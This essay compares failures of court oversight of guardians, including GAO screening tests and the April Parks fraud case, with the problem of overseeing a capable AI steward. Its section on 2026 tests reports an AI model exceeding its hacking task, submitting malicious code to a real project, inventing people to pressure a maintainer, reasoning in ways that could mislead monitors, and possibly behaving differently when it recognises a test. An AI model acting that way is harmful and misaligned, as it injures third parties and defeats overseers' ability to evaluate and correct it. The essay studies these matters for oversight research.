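# What failures of court-supervised guardianship teach about overseeing a more capable AI steward

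## How courts supervise guardians and how an AI steward differs

In a guardianship, a court gives a person or organisation the power to make decisions for an adult it has found unable to make them alone. The guardian may be a relative, a friend, a paid professional, a company or a public agency. Older American laws use the term "ward" for the person under guardianship, and newer ones use "protected person". Each state writes its own guardianship law, and the terms vary. In many states a conservator is a guardian who manages only money and property, but in California a conservator may also make personal decisions.

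Wards mostly cannot check what their guardians do, so the law gives that job to a court. Guardianship is an old example of what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) that acts for it and knows more than it does. An AI steward, meaning an AI system with wide discretion to manage people's affairs for them, would raise the same problem. People who handed their savings, bills and medical appointments to a system far more capable than themselves would be in roughly the ward's position, and someone else would have to check what the system did. Courts have long tried to check guardians, often badly, and the thefts, audits and reforms that followed are evidence about what works when the principal is weak.

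### From petition to termination

A guardianship begins with a petition, which in most states anyone may file, according to the US Department of Justice's *Guardianship* guide. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Anatomy of a Guardianship* (2023) gives an example. Gloria, an 86-year-old widow with dementia, lives with her son Felipe, who is unemployed and drinks heavily. Gloria's daughter Sonia visits from another state, finds her mother malnourished and confused, with bills unpaid and her bank card missing, and files a petition.

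Gloria must then receive written notice, typically 14 days before the hearing. The court may send an investigator to interview her and may order a clinical evaluation, but incapacity is a legal finding, and a diagnosis of dementia is not enough to establish it. In most states the judge needs clear and convincing evidence. The Department of Justice's *Guardianship Overview* lists three conditions for guardianship: the person cannot make critical decisions, no alternative is in place (such as a power of attorney, which authorises someone else to act for them), and the person or their resources would face substantial harm without the court's intervention.

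If the judge agrees, the court issues an order that names the guardian and should specify the extent of the guardian's authority. The guardian may decide where Gloria lives and what medical treatment she receives, including at the end of her life, and may buy and sell her property. Gloria may lose the right to vote, to marry, to sign a contract or to bring a lawsuit. Losing the rights to contract and to sue seriously weakens oversight, because a ward may be unable to hire a lawyer or a new agent, as an ordinary client with a bad agent would. Courts can issue limited orders that leave the ward some of these rights, and recent law and practice favour them.

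A guardian is a fiduciary, which means the law requires them to put the ward's interests above their own (the duty of loyalty) and to act with competence and diligence (the duty of care). Statutes and court orders give only general guidance on particular decisions, so the National Guardianship Association publishes standards for making them. Under these standards, the guardian first asks what the ward wants. If the ward cannot say, the guardian works out what the ward would have wanted, and relies on the ward's best interest only if that also fails.

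Relatives often serve as guardians for free, but guardians who charge usually take their fee from the ward's money, with the court's approval. The ward therefore pays for an agent they did not choose and may not be able to dismiss. Some state and local programmes treat unusually high fees as a warning sign, according to *Elder Abuse* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

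A guardian who controls money first files an inventory of what the ward owns and owes, and then, usually once a year, an accounting that shows the opening balance, income, spending and closing balance. According to the National Center on Elder Abuse, if the opening balance does not match the previous year's closing balance, the guardian or someone else may have taken money. A guardian with authority over personal matters reports on the ward's welfare instead. The court may also require a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to cover losses up to a fixed sum, or order a restricted account from which the guardian cannot draw without permission. In practice, the extent of court oversight "varies tremendously", according to the Department of Justice.

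A court that finds abuse can limit the guardian's access to accounts, appoint an investigator or co-guardian, impose a fine, remove the guardian or end the guardianship. Most guardianships end when the ward dies. Every state lets wards petition to have their rights restored, but a ward may not know this, may not find a lawyer willing to take a client whose mental capacity is in doubt, and may face a guardian who opposes the request.

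### Five steps of oversight

All of this makes it natural to say that the court checks the guardian. But the check consists of several separate acts, often by different people, and any of them can fail while the others go smoothly:

1. The guardian files a report.
2. Someone reads it.
3. Someone checks it against outside records, meaning evidence that the guardian did not write and cannot easily alter, such as statements sent directly by a bank.
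4. Someone with authority acts on the finding.
5. Someone makes good the loss.

A false accounting that is filed on time easily gets through filing and reading. Only comparing it with outside records is likely to expose it, and exposing it does not by itself return any money to the ward.

The Justice Department-funded *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) surveyed court officials and other guardianship experts about their data. Courts were most often able to compile totals for case types and for whether inventories, accountings and annual reports had arrived on time. Few could say how many complaints they had received and investigated, or how many guardians they had removed for cause. A court system may therefore be able to show that its guardians file on time without knowing whether its oversight has caught any who steal.

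People can also provide outside evidence. Relatives complain, visitors check on wards, and Adult Protective Services (the state agencies that investigate mistreatment of vulnerable adults) sometimes pass allegations to the court. Teaster and colleagues found that all these sources were limited. Most states have no formal complaint process for guardianship, and most have no visitor programme.

Part of the trouble is that courts exist to decide disputes and then move on. In all but 17 states, guardianship cases go to general courts, whose judges also hear felonies, divorces and traffic cases. Nearly all of a court's other cases end with the judgment, but its work on a guardianship begins when it appoints the guardian. *Scan of the Guardianship Abuse and Fraud Data Landscape* (2023), a companion volume by Teaster and colleagues, cites a state official who said that courts in that state mark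 a guardianship "closed" as soon as the judge appoints a guardian, because the state rates judges on how quickly they dispose of cases.

### How common abuse is

In 2016, GAO concluded that the national extent of abuse by guardians was unknown, because there were no reliable figures for the number of guardians, older adults under guardianship or abuse cases. Court officials in six states could not supply these figures. Officials and advocates told GAO that financial exploitation appeared to be among the most common kinds of abuse, but this was only their impression. GAO also described eight closed cases that had ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, and warned against generalising from them.

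Guardianship data had improved only a little by the time Teaster, Wood and their colleagues produced their *Scan of the Legal, Policy, and Practice Context and Considerations* (2023), which followed a request from two senators in 2021. Their best estimate of the number of adult guardianships was 1.3 million, extrapolated from the varying reports of selected states. They interviewed 25 people, most of them court staff from 16 states, and sent a survey to more than 200 others. Thirty-four people, from 20 states, answered at least some of it. Respondents from at least 14 states said their courts could readily count their guardianship cases. That is progress, since a Senate committee had found in 2018 that very few states could. But the survey may overstate how common this is nationally, because officials with a working database had more reason to reply. Abuse is much harder to count than cases,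 and the team found that even states with good data and aggressive monitoring could not confidently say how much confirmed abuse they had.

That leaves the cases that come to light, and each source captures only certain kinds. Appeals court opinions cover disputes that somebody had the money and the will to litigate. Disciplinary files cover certified professionals and omit most guardians who are relatives. Journalists, as Teaster and colleagues note, tend to pick sensational family fights. A ward with no relatives and a guardian who keeps plausible books will appear in none of these sources. Known cases therefore understate how often abuse happens and probably make it look more sensational than it usually is. They also over-represent clumsy thieves, which matters for any comparison with AI, where the worry is about an agent that is good at not getting caught.

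Many guardians act in their wards' interests. A study of Adult Protective Services reports at sites in six states found that financial exploitation occurred more often through powers of attorney than through guardians. Agents under a power of attorney usually have no court supervision, but the finding doesn't show that supervision reduces exploitation. The risks can't be compared without knowing how many people have signed powers of attorney. Individual cases can show how a safeguard failed or held, but not how often.

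### Ward, court and guardian, and their AI counterparts

Guardianship has three parties. The guardian acts for the ward, whose interests are at stake, and the court appoints the guardian, checks the work and can remove the guardian. An AI steward takes the guardian's place, and its users take the ward's, or the public does where the system manages something for many people at once. No single party quite takes the court's place, so its functions would fall to the developers who build and can retrain the system, the auditors who examine it, and regulators.

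A judge does not train the guardian or live off the guardian's fees. The developer of an AI steward does something like both, which makes it an awkward overseer, yet it would have better access to the system than any other overseer. Users are better off than wards in one respect, because no court has taken away their right to sue or to switch providers, but it is less clear whether they would know when to use those rights.

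That doubt is a reason to compare AI stewards with guardians instead of with ordinary hired agents. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, cite a comment in the Restatement of Agency, the standard American summary of the common law on agents. Under that comment, a principal's right of control presupposes that the principal can still assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. A ward often can do none of these, which is why a court supervises the guardian. A user of a very capable AI steward could still give instructions and cancel the service, but might no longer be able to assess the steward's performance.

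Oversight can fail in two ways. In an *information gap*, the agent knows facts that the overseer does not. For example, a guardian might report spending $6,000 on a roof that was never built. A judge who saw the house and the bank records would spot the false entry at once. In an *ability gap*, the overseer could not judge the work well even with all the facts. Suppose an AI steward rearranges a family's savings through a long series of hedged trades. An auditor with a record of every trade and all the steward's notes still cannot tell whether the plan is prudent or quietly serves someone else. Kolt (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Governing AI Agents*. On the ability gap, Kolt quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that people choose an agent for specialised knowledge and so can never hope to check the agent's performance completely.

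The main limit of the comparison is that guardianship is a much better test of the information gap than of the ability gap. Judges lack facts, time and staff, but they are not usually less intelligent than guardians. In the survey by Teaster and colleagues, officials named overburdened and insufficient staff as the top barriers to collecting better data. Some ability gap exists, since a judge may not be an accountant or a physician, but a court can hire one who is the guardian's equal. If an AI steward outperforms every human expert, there may be no equally capable person to hire. Economic theory about agents who are smarter than their principals, and experiments with weak overseers, are more directly relevant to that situation than court records.

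The limit weakens lessons from safeguards that worked more than lessons from those that failed. A safeguard that worked on guardians worked on agents the overseer could understand, which is weak evidence about a steward the overseer could not understand. Not all failures carry over, though. Software could plausibly read accountings that went unread because the court had one clerk for thousands of files, but if an accounting fooled a competent reader, a more capable author would make that problem worse.

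### What legal scholars make of the analogy

Lawyers have begun to ask whether the duties that bind guardians, trustees and doctors could bind AI systems. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, give two justifications for such duties. One is that the principal has entrusted power to someone better informed and is vulnerable as a result. The other, an economic one, is that nobody can write a contract covering everything an expert agent might do, so the law fills the gaps with general duties and lets a court review the agent's conduct afterwards. Benthall and Shekman think both conditions hold for many uses of AI. They propose that the designer settle the context in which the system will work, identify its principals, assess their best interests and combine those interests where there are several principals. Loyalty then means alignment with the interests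 the designer has assessed, and care means following the good practice of the field.

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "assesses". Guardians face it too, which is why their standards of practice rank the ward's own wishes above anyone's view of the ward's good. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, encounters the same problem in conversational AI, which currently owes its users no fiduciary duty. Erickson wants such systems to disclose conflicts of interest, protect confidences and put the user's wellbeing above engagement. A critic might reply that a loyal system would nag its users and refuse, say, to help an adult choose a vape. Erickson answers that the system should warn and advise without acting as a moral authority, and that where to draw the line will depend on how severe and likely the harm is. This is sensible but leaves the steward a lot of discretion.

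Kolt focuses more on how to enforce these duties, and finds the usual methods inadequate. Incentives work on people because people want things for themselves, but robots "don't necessarily care about money", as the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey put it in a line Kolt quotes. Giving an AI agent its own wealth to care about would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to remove. Monitoring is hard because AI agents act quickly, operate at scale and make decisions that people find unintuitive. It is also somewhat circular to ask humans to supervise a system built to outperform them. Penalties do not deter an agent with no money or freedom to lose, and shutting one down may be costly, or the agent may resist.

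Kolt also argues that AI agents often fail through incompetence, while human agents fail through disloyalty. That contrast should fade as the systems improve. A steward far more capable than its users would make fewer honest mistakes, leaving the question of whose interests it was pursuing.

Unlike a court overseeing a guardian, developers can make an AI agent log everything it does, and they can read its intermediate reasoning and run experiments on it. Kolt adds that the written reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. A log that the steward writes is a self-report, like a guardian's accounting, whereas a bank server's log of the steward's payments is closer to a bank statement, provided that the steward cannot alter it.

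Desai and Riedl accept much of Kolt's diagnosis but reject the pessimism. They think Kolt holds AI agents to enforcement methods designed for humans, although software has its own controls. They would use agency law only by analogy, as a list of harms to avoid. They would rely largely on application programming interfaces, the channels through which one program requests actions from another, because a shop or a bank can decline to offer actions that an agent should not take. They would also add loyalty and the avoidance of conflicts to the training that aligns a model with human values, which they find currently lacks both. Like the restricted account in guardianship, a restricted interface works without anyone having to understand the agent's reasons. It also has the same weakness, because a steward with wide discretion needs permission to do most of the things that could hurt its user,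 and an interface that lets it sell a house also lets it make a bad sale.

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, and outsiders can steer it by planting instructions in the documents it reads. They cite a test of 23 language models in which the majority recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and an incident in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. In both cases the behaviour looked like disloyalty, although no bribe was needed to produce it.

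Their last objection concerns who pays for losses. A guardian who steals can be removed, ordered to repay the money and sometimes imprisoned. An AI agent has no assets to repay anyone, so a company has to pay, and Erickson accepts that in practice the fiduciary duty would rest on the companies that design and deploy the system. Cheong and colleagues doubt that existing law would make those companies pay. When several firms have shaped the agent and few leave traceable evidence of what they contributed, an injured user may be unable to prove which one caused the loss.

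## GAO's undercover test of guardian screening

All five steps of oversight come after a court has given someone control of the ward's money. Screening comes before, and if it reliably kept dishonest people out, courts could supervise guardians much less. For *Guardianships* (2010), written for the Senate's Special Committee on Aging, GAO tested screening by seeking approval for two fictitious guardians.

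### Two invented applicants

At the time, 13 states offered certification for guardians, and 11 of them required it for some professional guardians but generally exempted relatives. GAO's investigators invented two applicants. One had a dead person's Social Security number, and the other had a credit score of 528, $30,000 of debt and a repossessed car. One of them claimed a law degree, and the other claimed three years at a guardianship firm that the investigators had made up.

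Both applicants met the certification requirements in all four states where they applied: Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina. Illinois and Nevada relied on an exam run by a private nonprofit. The nonprofit did not ask for Social Security numbers or verify anyone's qualifications. New York required a seven-hour course with no test, followed by a form requesting Social Security numbers, but the courts never used the numbers to run a criminal or credit check. New York law bars people with felony convictions from serving as guardians, and court officials told GAO that they relied on guardians to disclose any convictions. In North Carolina, where certification is voluntary, the exam proctor accepted one applicant's fake driving licence and did not ask to see the other's.

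The exams tested knowledge, and the investigators had to study for them. The national exam covered ethical principles and best practice, but a person who intends to steal can learn these as well as anyone else.

GAO chose states where it expected to get through. It avoided those that took fingerprints, which might have exposed the investigators, and those with long training courses. Six of the 13 states took fingerprints and three ran credit checks, so GAO's success in all four states it tested is weak evidence about the other nine. The test also ended at certification. A judge might still have turned either applicant down, although officials in Illinois and Nevada said their local courts did not run background or credit checks.

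### Twenty closed cases

GAO also examined 20 cases in which guardians had taken a total of $5.4 million from 158 victims. It chose from cases in the previous 15 years that had ended in a criminal conviction or a finding of civil or administrative liability, favouring those that involved professional guardians, agencies with several wards, or relatives who had caused large losses. It also considered location, the number of victims and whether federal money was at stake.

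GAO found that courts had inadequately screened the guardian in 6 of the 20 cases and inadequately supervised the guardian in 12. In 11, courts and federal agencies had failed to tell each other about an abusive guardian. Some cases involved more than one failure. In Washington State, a guardian passed a criminal background check, but the court did not check her credit and so missed the $87,000 she owed in tax liens. A month after her appointment, the federal government filed another lien, for $31,000, and the court kept her on. She later ran up tens of thousands of dollars in unnecessary fees on her ward's estate.

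Better screening would not have prevented every case of abuse. A Missouri taxi driver with a conviction for armed robbery took more than $640,000 from a man with Alzheimer's disease. Any criminal check would have revealed the conviction, but police and prosecutors told GAO that he had gained control through signed documents, without a probate hearing. In the District of Columbia, a lawyer serving as guardian left the chequebook to a secretary whom she had once defended on theft charges, and the secretary forged 34 cheques on one ward's account. Screening the lawyer would not have covered the secretary, just as screening an AI steward would not cover other AI agents to which it passes work.

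Like other known cases of abuse, these 20 can't show how common abuse is, because all of them ended in a finding against the guardian and there are no honest guardians for comparison. At best they suggest how often screening had failed among guardians who were caught, and GAO's preferences in choosing cases skew even that. A court choosing a guardian needs to know how likely an applicant with a warning sign is to steal, which these cases can't show.

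Nobody has the real numbers, but invented ones can show the difference. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 guardians steal, and that 6 of the thieves and 98 of the honest guardians have tax liens. The chance that a guardian steals is then about 6% for those with a lien, compared with 2% for guardians overall. A court that refused everyone with a lien would turn away 98 honest people to stop 6 thieves, and would still appoint the other 14 thieves.

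### What a clean record is worth

Eight years after GAO's test, about 20 states required some kind of criminal background check and a few also looked at credit history, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Detecting Exploitation by Conservators* (2018). National standards for probate courts recommend criminal checks because the ward is vulnerable and the opportunities for misuse are large. That seems reasonable for a cheap precaution, but the Center found no information on how well the checks detect exploitation by conservators.

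Background checks probably miss a lot, because many cases of elder abuse are never prosecuted, and the National Center for State Courts says that even prosecuted cases may not show up in a check. Screening therefore depends on the supervision it is supposed to make less necessary. If a court never compares accountings with bank statements, a guardian can steal from one ward and apply to look after the next with a clean record. An applicant who uses a dead person's identity can also hide past misconduct that was recorded.

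Credit history shows financial pressure, which GAO treats as a risk factor for theft, but plenty of people in debt are honest. Some judges hold a hearing where the applicant can explain poor credit. The probate court in Richland County, South Carolina, may appoint someone with poor credit and then require more frequent accountings or a restricted account. Credit history is weak evidence of whether someone can be trusted, but a court can still use it to decide how closely to supervise them.

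### Testing a steward instead of checking its past

A court cannot test a prospective guardian on a hundred fake estates to see which ones get robbed, but an AI developer can run roughly that test on a model. It can run the same model thousands of times, tempt it to misbehave, and return to the point just before a bad decision to change one detail. This ought to be far better evidence than a criminal record. Work on one of Anthropic's models in 2026 shows how much such testing can reveal and what its limits are.

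In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Before these incidents, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of its earlier model Opus 4.8 in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

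AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI noticed only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual network traffic.

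Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already attributed this incident and some similar ones to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so its tests had found them but had not shown how severe they could become.

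### Replaying the incident

AISI then replayed the model's decision with altered information, which no court can do with a guardian. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The investigators added up to 16 clarifications to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program faked the internet's responses, or stopped and asked it directly about the situation. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification.

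After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run, counting preparations as well as completed acts. When the investigators also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition therefore worked much better than information about who would be hurt. This is a problem for a steward with wide discretion, because nobody can list in advance everything it must not do.

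Five other models also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between words and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5. The result should still worry anyone who plans to vet a steward by interviewing it, since GAO's investigators could also give the right answers about ethics.

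Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer in the reasoning that accompanied the attacks, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often pointed out that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. It gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, so incompetence alone is unlikely to explain them. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one of Anthropic's separate incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate.

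AISI wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target, to see whether the July incident was a fluke. It recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
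| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 differed widely here, although they had looked roughly alike in Anthropic's broad assessment. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have behaved worse with more room. But a general good-conduct rating is evidently of little use in predicting how a model will respond to a particular kind of temptation. GPT-5.5, in the last row, never attempted a delivery, but its reasoning was mostly about obstacles rather than scruples. Its clean record may therefore reflect a lack of opportunity,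 like that of a guardian who has never had access to a large account.

### When the model recognises the test

The newest Anthropic models did very well, but this result is hard to interpret because of possible *evaluation awareness*, an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two forms, which bias results in opposite directions. A model may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks the people in a scenario are simulated, and better if it suspects that the scenario is a test of its conduct.

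Mythos 5 raised the second possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Later Anthropic models raised that possibility much more often, so AISI could not say whether they attacked less because training had improved them or because they had recognised the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

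All these figures come from what the models wrote or answered, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to detect such awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic does not estimate how the choices changed. The audit would still be informative if awareness made the model only slightly more careful, but without that estimate a large share of the transcripts remains in doubt.

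More realistic tests might help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, April 2026) describes a test setting that none of the models tried could reliably tell from real use. It is unclear how long that will last, because in AISI's later experiments each new OpenAI model was more likely than the one before to call its surroundings fake. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A steward far more capable than its testers would presumably be even better at noticing their mistakes.

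Misconduct in a test is still informative. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take it seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said this when the person involved was real. They also cite OpenAI's finding that one of its models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of internal traffic from real use. A steward with that habit might treat someone's actual savings as part of an exercise. Good conduct is weaker evidence, just as a clean record is weaker evidence than a conviction. A developer could reasonably refuse to release a steward that steals in tests. For one that passes, the Richland County approach of starting with a restricted account and checking the bank's records often seems about right.

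## April Parks in Nevada: false reports and the right to a lawyer

Nevada was one of the four states that certified GAO's invented guardians. Five years later, a private guardian there still needed little more than a certificate from the nonprofit that GAO had fooled, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Courts, lawmakers working on protection for weakest citizens*. April Parks, who ran a company called A Private Professional Guardian from Boulder City, near Las Vegas, was one of the busiest private guardians, often with 50 to 100 wards at a time. In 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison. The family court in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, had been responsible for checking her work.

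### How Parks gained control

Parks found wards through a "vast referral network" of lawyers, doctors and rehabilitation facilities, the journalist Rachel Aviv said in KNPR's *Guardianship System In Nevada Under Scrutiny* (2017). Parks had also won a contract that would have made her the first choice for guardianship referrals from six Las Vegas hospitals, according to KTNV's *Private guardian April Parks behind bars in Las Vegas*.

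Hospitals can gain from a guardianship too. The Legal Aid Center of Southern Nevada's *Report on First Full Year of Operations Under Nevada's Right to Counsel* (2018) describes a hospital that hired a private guardian to seek guardianship of a 76-year-old woman, who insisted she could look after herself. The stated plan was to enrol her in benefits that would pay for her hospital stay and then find her a group home. Such a hospital has little reason to ask whether the patient needs a guardian.

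Parks's petitions met little resistance in court. Petitioners could apply *ex parte*, so the judge did not have to hear from the proposed ward or the family. Elizabeth Brickfield, a lawyer on the state supreme court's guardianship commission, told KNPR that a single overloaded judge had to rely on the petitioner's documents. According to KTNV's *Guardianship crimes occurred in courtroom*, the court let Parks use fraudulent medical records to prove that people needed a guardian.

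Few wards had anyone to object for them. A court review found that 85% had no lawyer during the process (NASGA, *Few Clark County guardianship cases are in compliance*, 2016). Courts appointed lawyers only for people who asked for one and could not hire their own (National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, *Nevada Sup. Ct. Commission urges expansion of right to counsel*, 2016), so people who did not know about a petition could not ask.

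Rudy and Rennie North, a couple in their seventies, learned that they had a guardian when Parks came to their door over the Labor Day weekend of 2013. She told them she was moving them to an assisted living home and would call the police if they refused. Their daughter, who lived a few minutes away, came to visit and found them gone. Within about a month, most of their belongings had been removed. Nobody had asked the daughter whether her parents needed a guardian, although she could have told a judge a good deal about it.

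### What she billed and what she filed

Parks charged by the hour. Adam and Homa Woodrum, two lawyers who later examined her cases for the county's public guardian, found that she had billed accounts at least twice for the same service on the same day. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Questions surround professional guardian who left Nevada* (2016) reports that she also charged wards $170 an hour to open their mail and billed several hours of this a month. The Woodrums put the double billing of one ward, Norman Weinstock, at more than $23,000.

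Duplicate charges are harder to spot when they are spread across several wards. If a guardian bills one ward $170 twice for the same hour of mail, anyone who reads that ward's account carefully can see it. KTNV reports that Parks charged $100 an hour to deliver small Christmas gifts such as socks and popcorn. Suppose, with otherwise invented figures, that an employee spends two hours delivering gifts to ten wards in one home. The work costs $200, or $20 a ward. If each ward pays for both hours, the bills come to $2,000, but each accounting shows one believable visit, so only someone who compares the accountings will notice.

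Parks also billed for errands that did take place. Her husband drove to the courthouse and queued to file papers that he could have submitted online, and wards paid for bank deposits made in person when direct deposit was available. The court's stamp and the bank's receipt would confirm these errands, so a reviewer could object only by judging whether they were worth doing. That is easy with a trip to the courthouse, but an AI steward paid by the task could create thousands of unnecessary steps and log every one truthfully.

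Outright theft is easier to detect. A bank investigator exposed Patience Bristol, another Clark County guardian, who stole at least $200,000 from four wards. Michael Olsen, a lawyer for one of them, told the Review-Journal that it was much trickier to prosecute guardians who overcharge for legitimate services.

Parks's filings also contained plain falsehoods. Weinstock told a judge in 2016 that he had read paperwork in which she claimed to have bought him thousands of dollars' worth of clothes. He remembered only a pair of sneakers, two pairs of slippers and some clothes that did not fit. In another case, prosecutors alleged that Parks and others filed papers 19 days after a woman's death implying that she was alive and needed a change of guardian, which a death certificate would have disproved (Goodyear, *Ex-BC guardian indicted on additional felony charges*).

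### Why the court approved it

One family court judge and one hearing master, an official who hears cases on a judge's behalf, handled all of the county's guardianship cases, which involved more than 8,000 wards, according to the Las Vegas Sun (2015). The court's old software did not alert anyone when a guardian failed to file an accounting. A 2016 review found that fewer than half of the cases complied with state law, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Few Clark County guardianship cases are in compliance with Nevada laws*.

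The court may not have known how many wards it had. The Nevada Supreme Court's *Final Report* (2016), from the commission on which Brickfield sat, lists 8,737 open adult cases in May 2015 and 2,805 in September 2016, although about 65 new petitions arrived each month. Most of the difference is probably old files that nobody had closed.

The two officials in charge said they lacked the money, staff and authority to prevent exploitation. Those limits explain much of the failure, but Washoe County, which includes Reno, had a similarly troubled system and improved it without extra money. Its judges gave wards more say and narrowed guardians' powers, and advocates for the elderly said complaints fell sharply.

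Parks did not always get court approval for her fees. A judge ordered her to return $22,000 to Weinstock because no court had authorised it. When she did get approval, it may have made matters worse, because a court that approves bills without checking them gives the guardian a defence against anyone who questions the bills later. Homa Woodrum told KNPR that guardians who enriched themselves and their associates could seem "on the up and up" because a judge had signed off on the payments.

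### Who discovered the abuse

Complaints about private guardians in Las Vegas began years before anyone investigated Parks. Terry Williams noticed a pattern of trouble in guardianship files while dealing with her father's will, and tried several times to report fraud to the police. On her last attempt, in 2006, they told her it was "not a police matter". Elizabeth Indig had been trying to regain legal responsibility for her mother since a private guardian took over in 2012. In 2015, a police lieutenant told county commissioners that his department could do little about such complaints because oversight was the court's job, but the court relied on the guardians' paperwork.

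Journalists got the authorities to act. *The Vegas Voice*, a monthly for older residents, reported on the problem first and prompted the Las Vegas Review-Journal's own investigation, according to the Review-Journal editorial *Victims of guardianship travesty finally receive justice*. KTNV broadcast the Norths' story in February 2015, 17 months after Parks had moved them, and the Review-Journal series followed in April. The investigation of Parks began within a few months (Associated Press, 2018), about three years after Indig's mother entered the system and nine years after Williams's last visit to the police. Publicity did not stop Parks at once, since prosecutors alleged that her thefts continued until July 2016.

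The best evidence of double billing emerged almost by accident. In December 2015 Parks began resigning from 58 cases and blamed a new licensing law. The public guardian took over 39 of them, which let the Woodrums compare the accounts. Adam Woodrum noticed that Parks left only a few hundred dollars in the ward's account, however large the estate. The court could have made the same comparison earlier, but it treated each ward as a separate case.

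### Charges, pleas and losses

A grand jury indicted Parks in March 2017, and a smaller indictment followed in February 2018. She pleaded guilty to six charges in November 2018. The counts in the table come from the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Grand jury indicts Nevada guardian on more than 200 charges*, Goodyear and the Boulder City Review's *Ex-guardian pleads guilty to exploitation, theft*.

| Charge against Parks | March 2017 | February 2018 | Pleas, November 2018 |
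|---|---|---|---|
| Racketeering | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft | 42 | 0 | 2 |
| Exploitation of an older or vulnerable person | 37 | 1 | 3 |
| Offering a false document for filing | 74 | 6 | 0 |
| Perjury | 58 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 212 | 8 | 6 |

In the first indictment, 132 of the 212 counts were for false documents or perjury. Prosecutors put the thefts it covered at about $559,000 from 150 people, an average of roughly $3,700 each. Sums that small are easy to miss in any one account, and they don't include all the harm. The indictment put the Norths' loss from overbilling at $1,300, but Rudy North said the affair had cost him more than $1 million in assets.

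Parks entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant concedes only that prosecutors could prove their case, so she never admitted to a particular loss. The amended charges alleged that she had exploited one couple for more than $708,000 and about 40 other people for nearly $418,000. The court ordered her, her office manager and her husband to repay more than $550,000.

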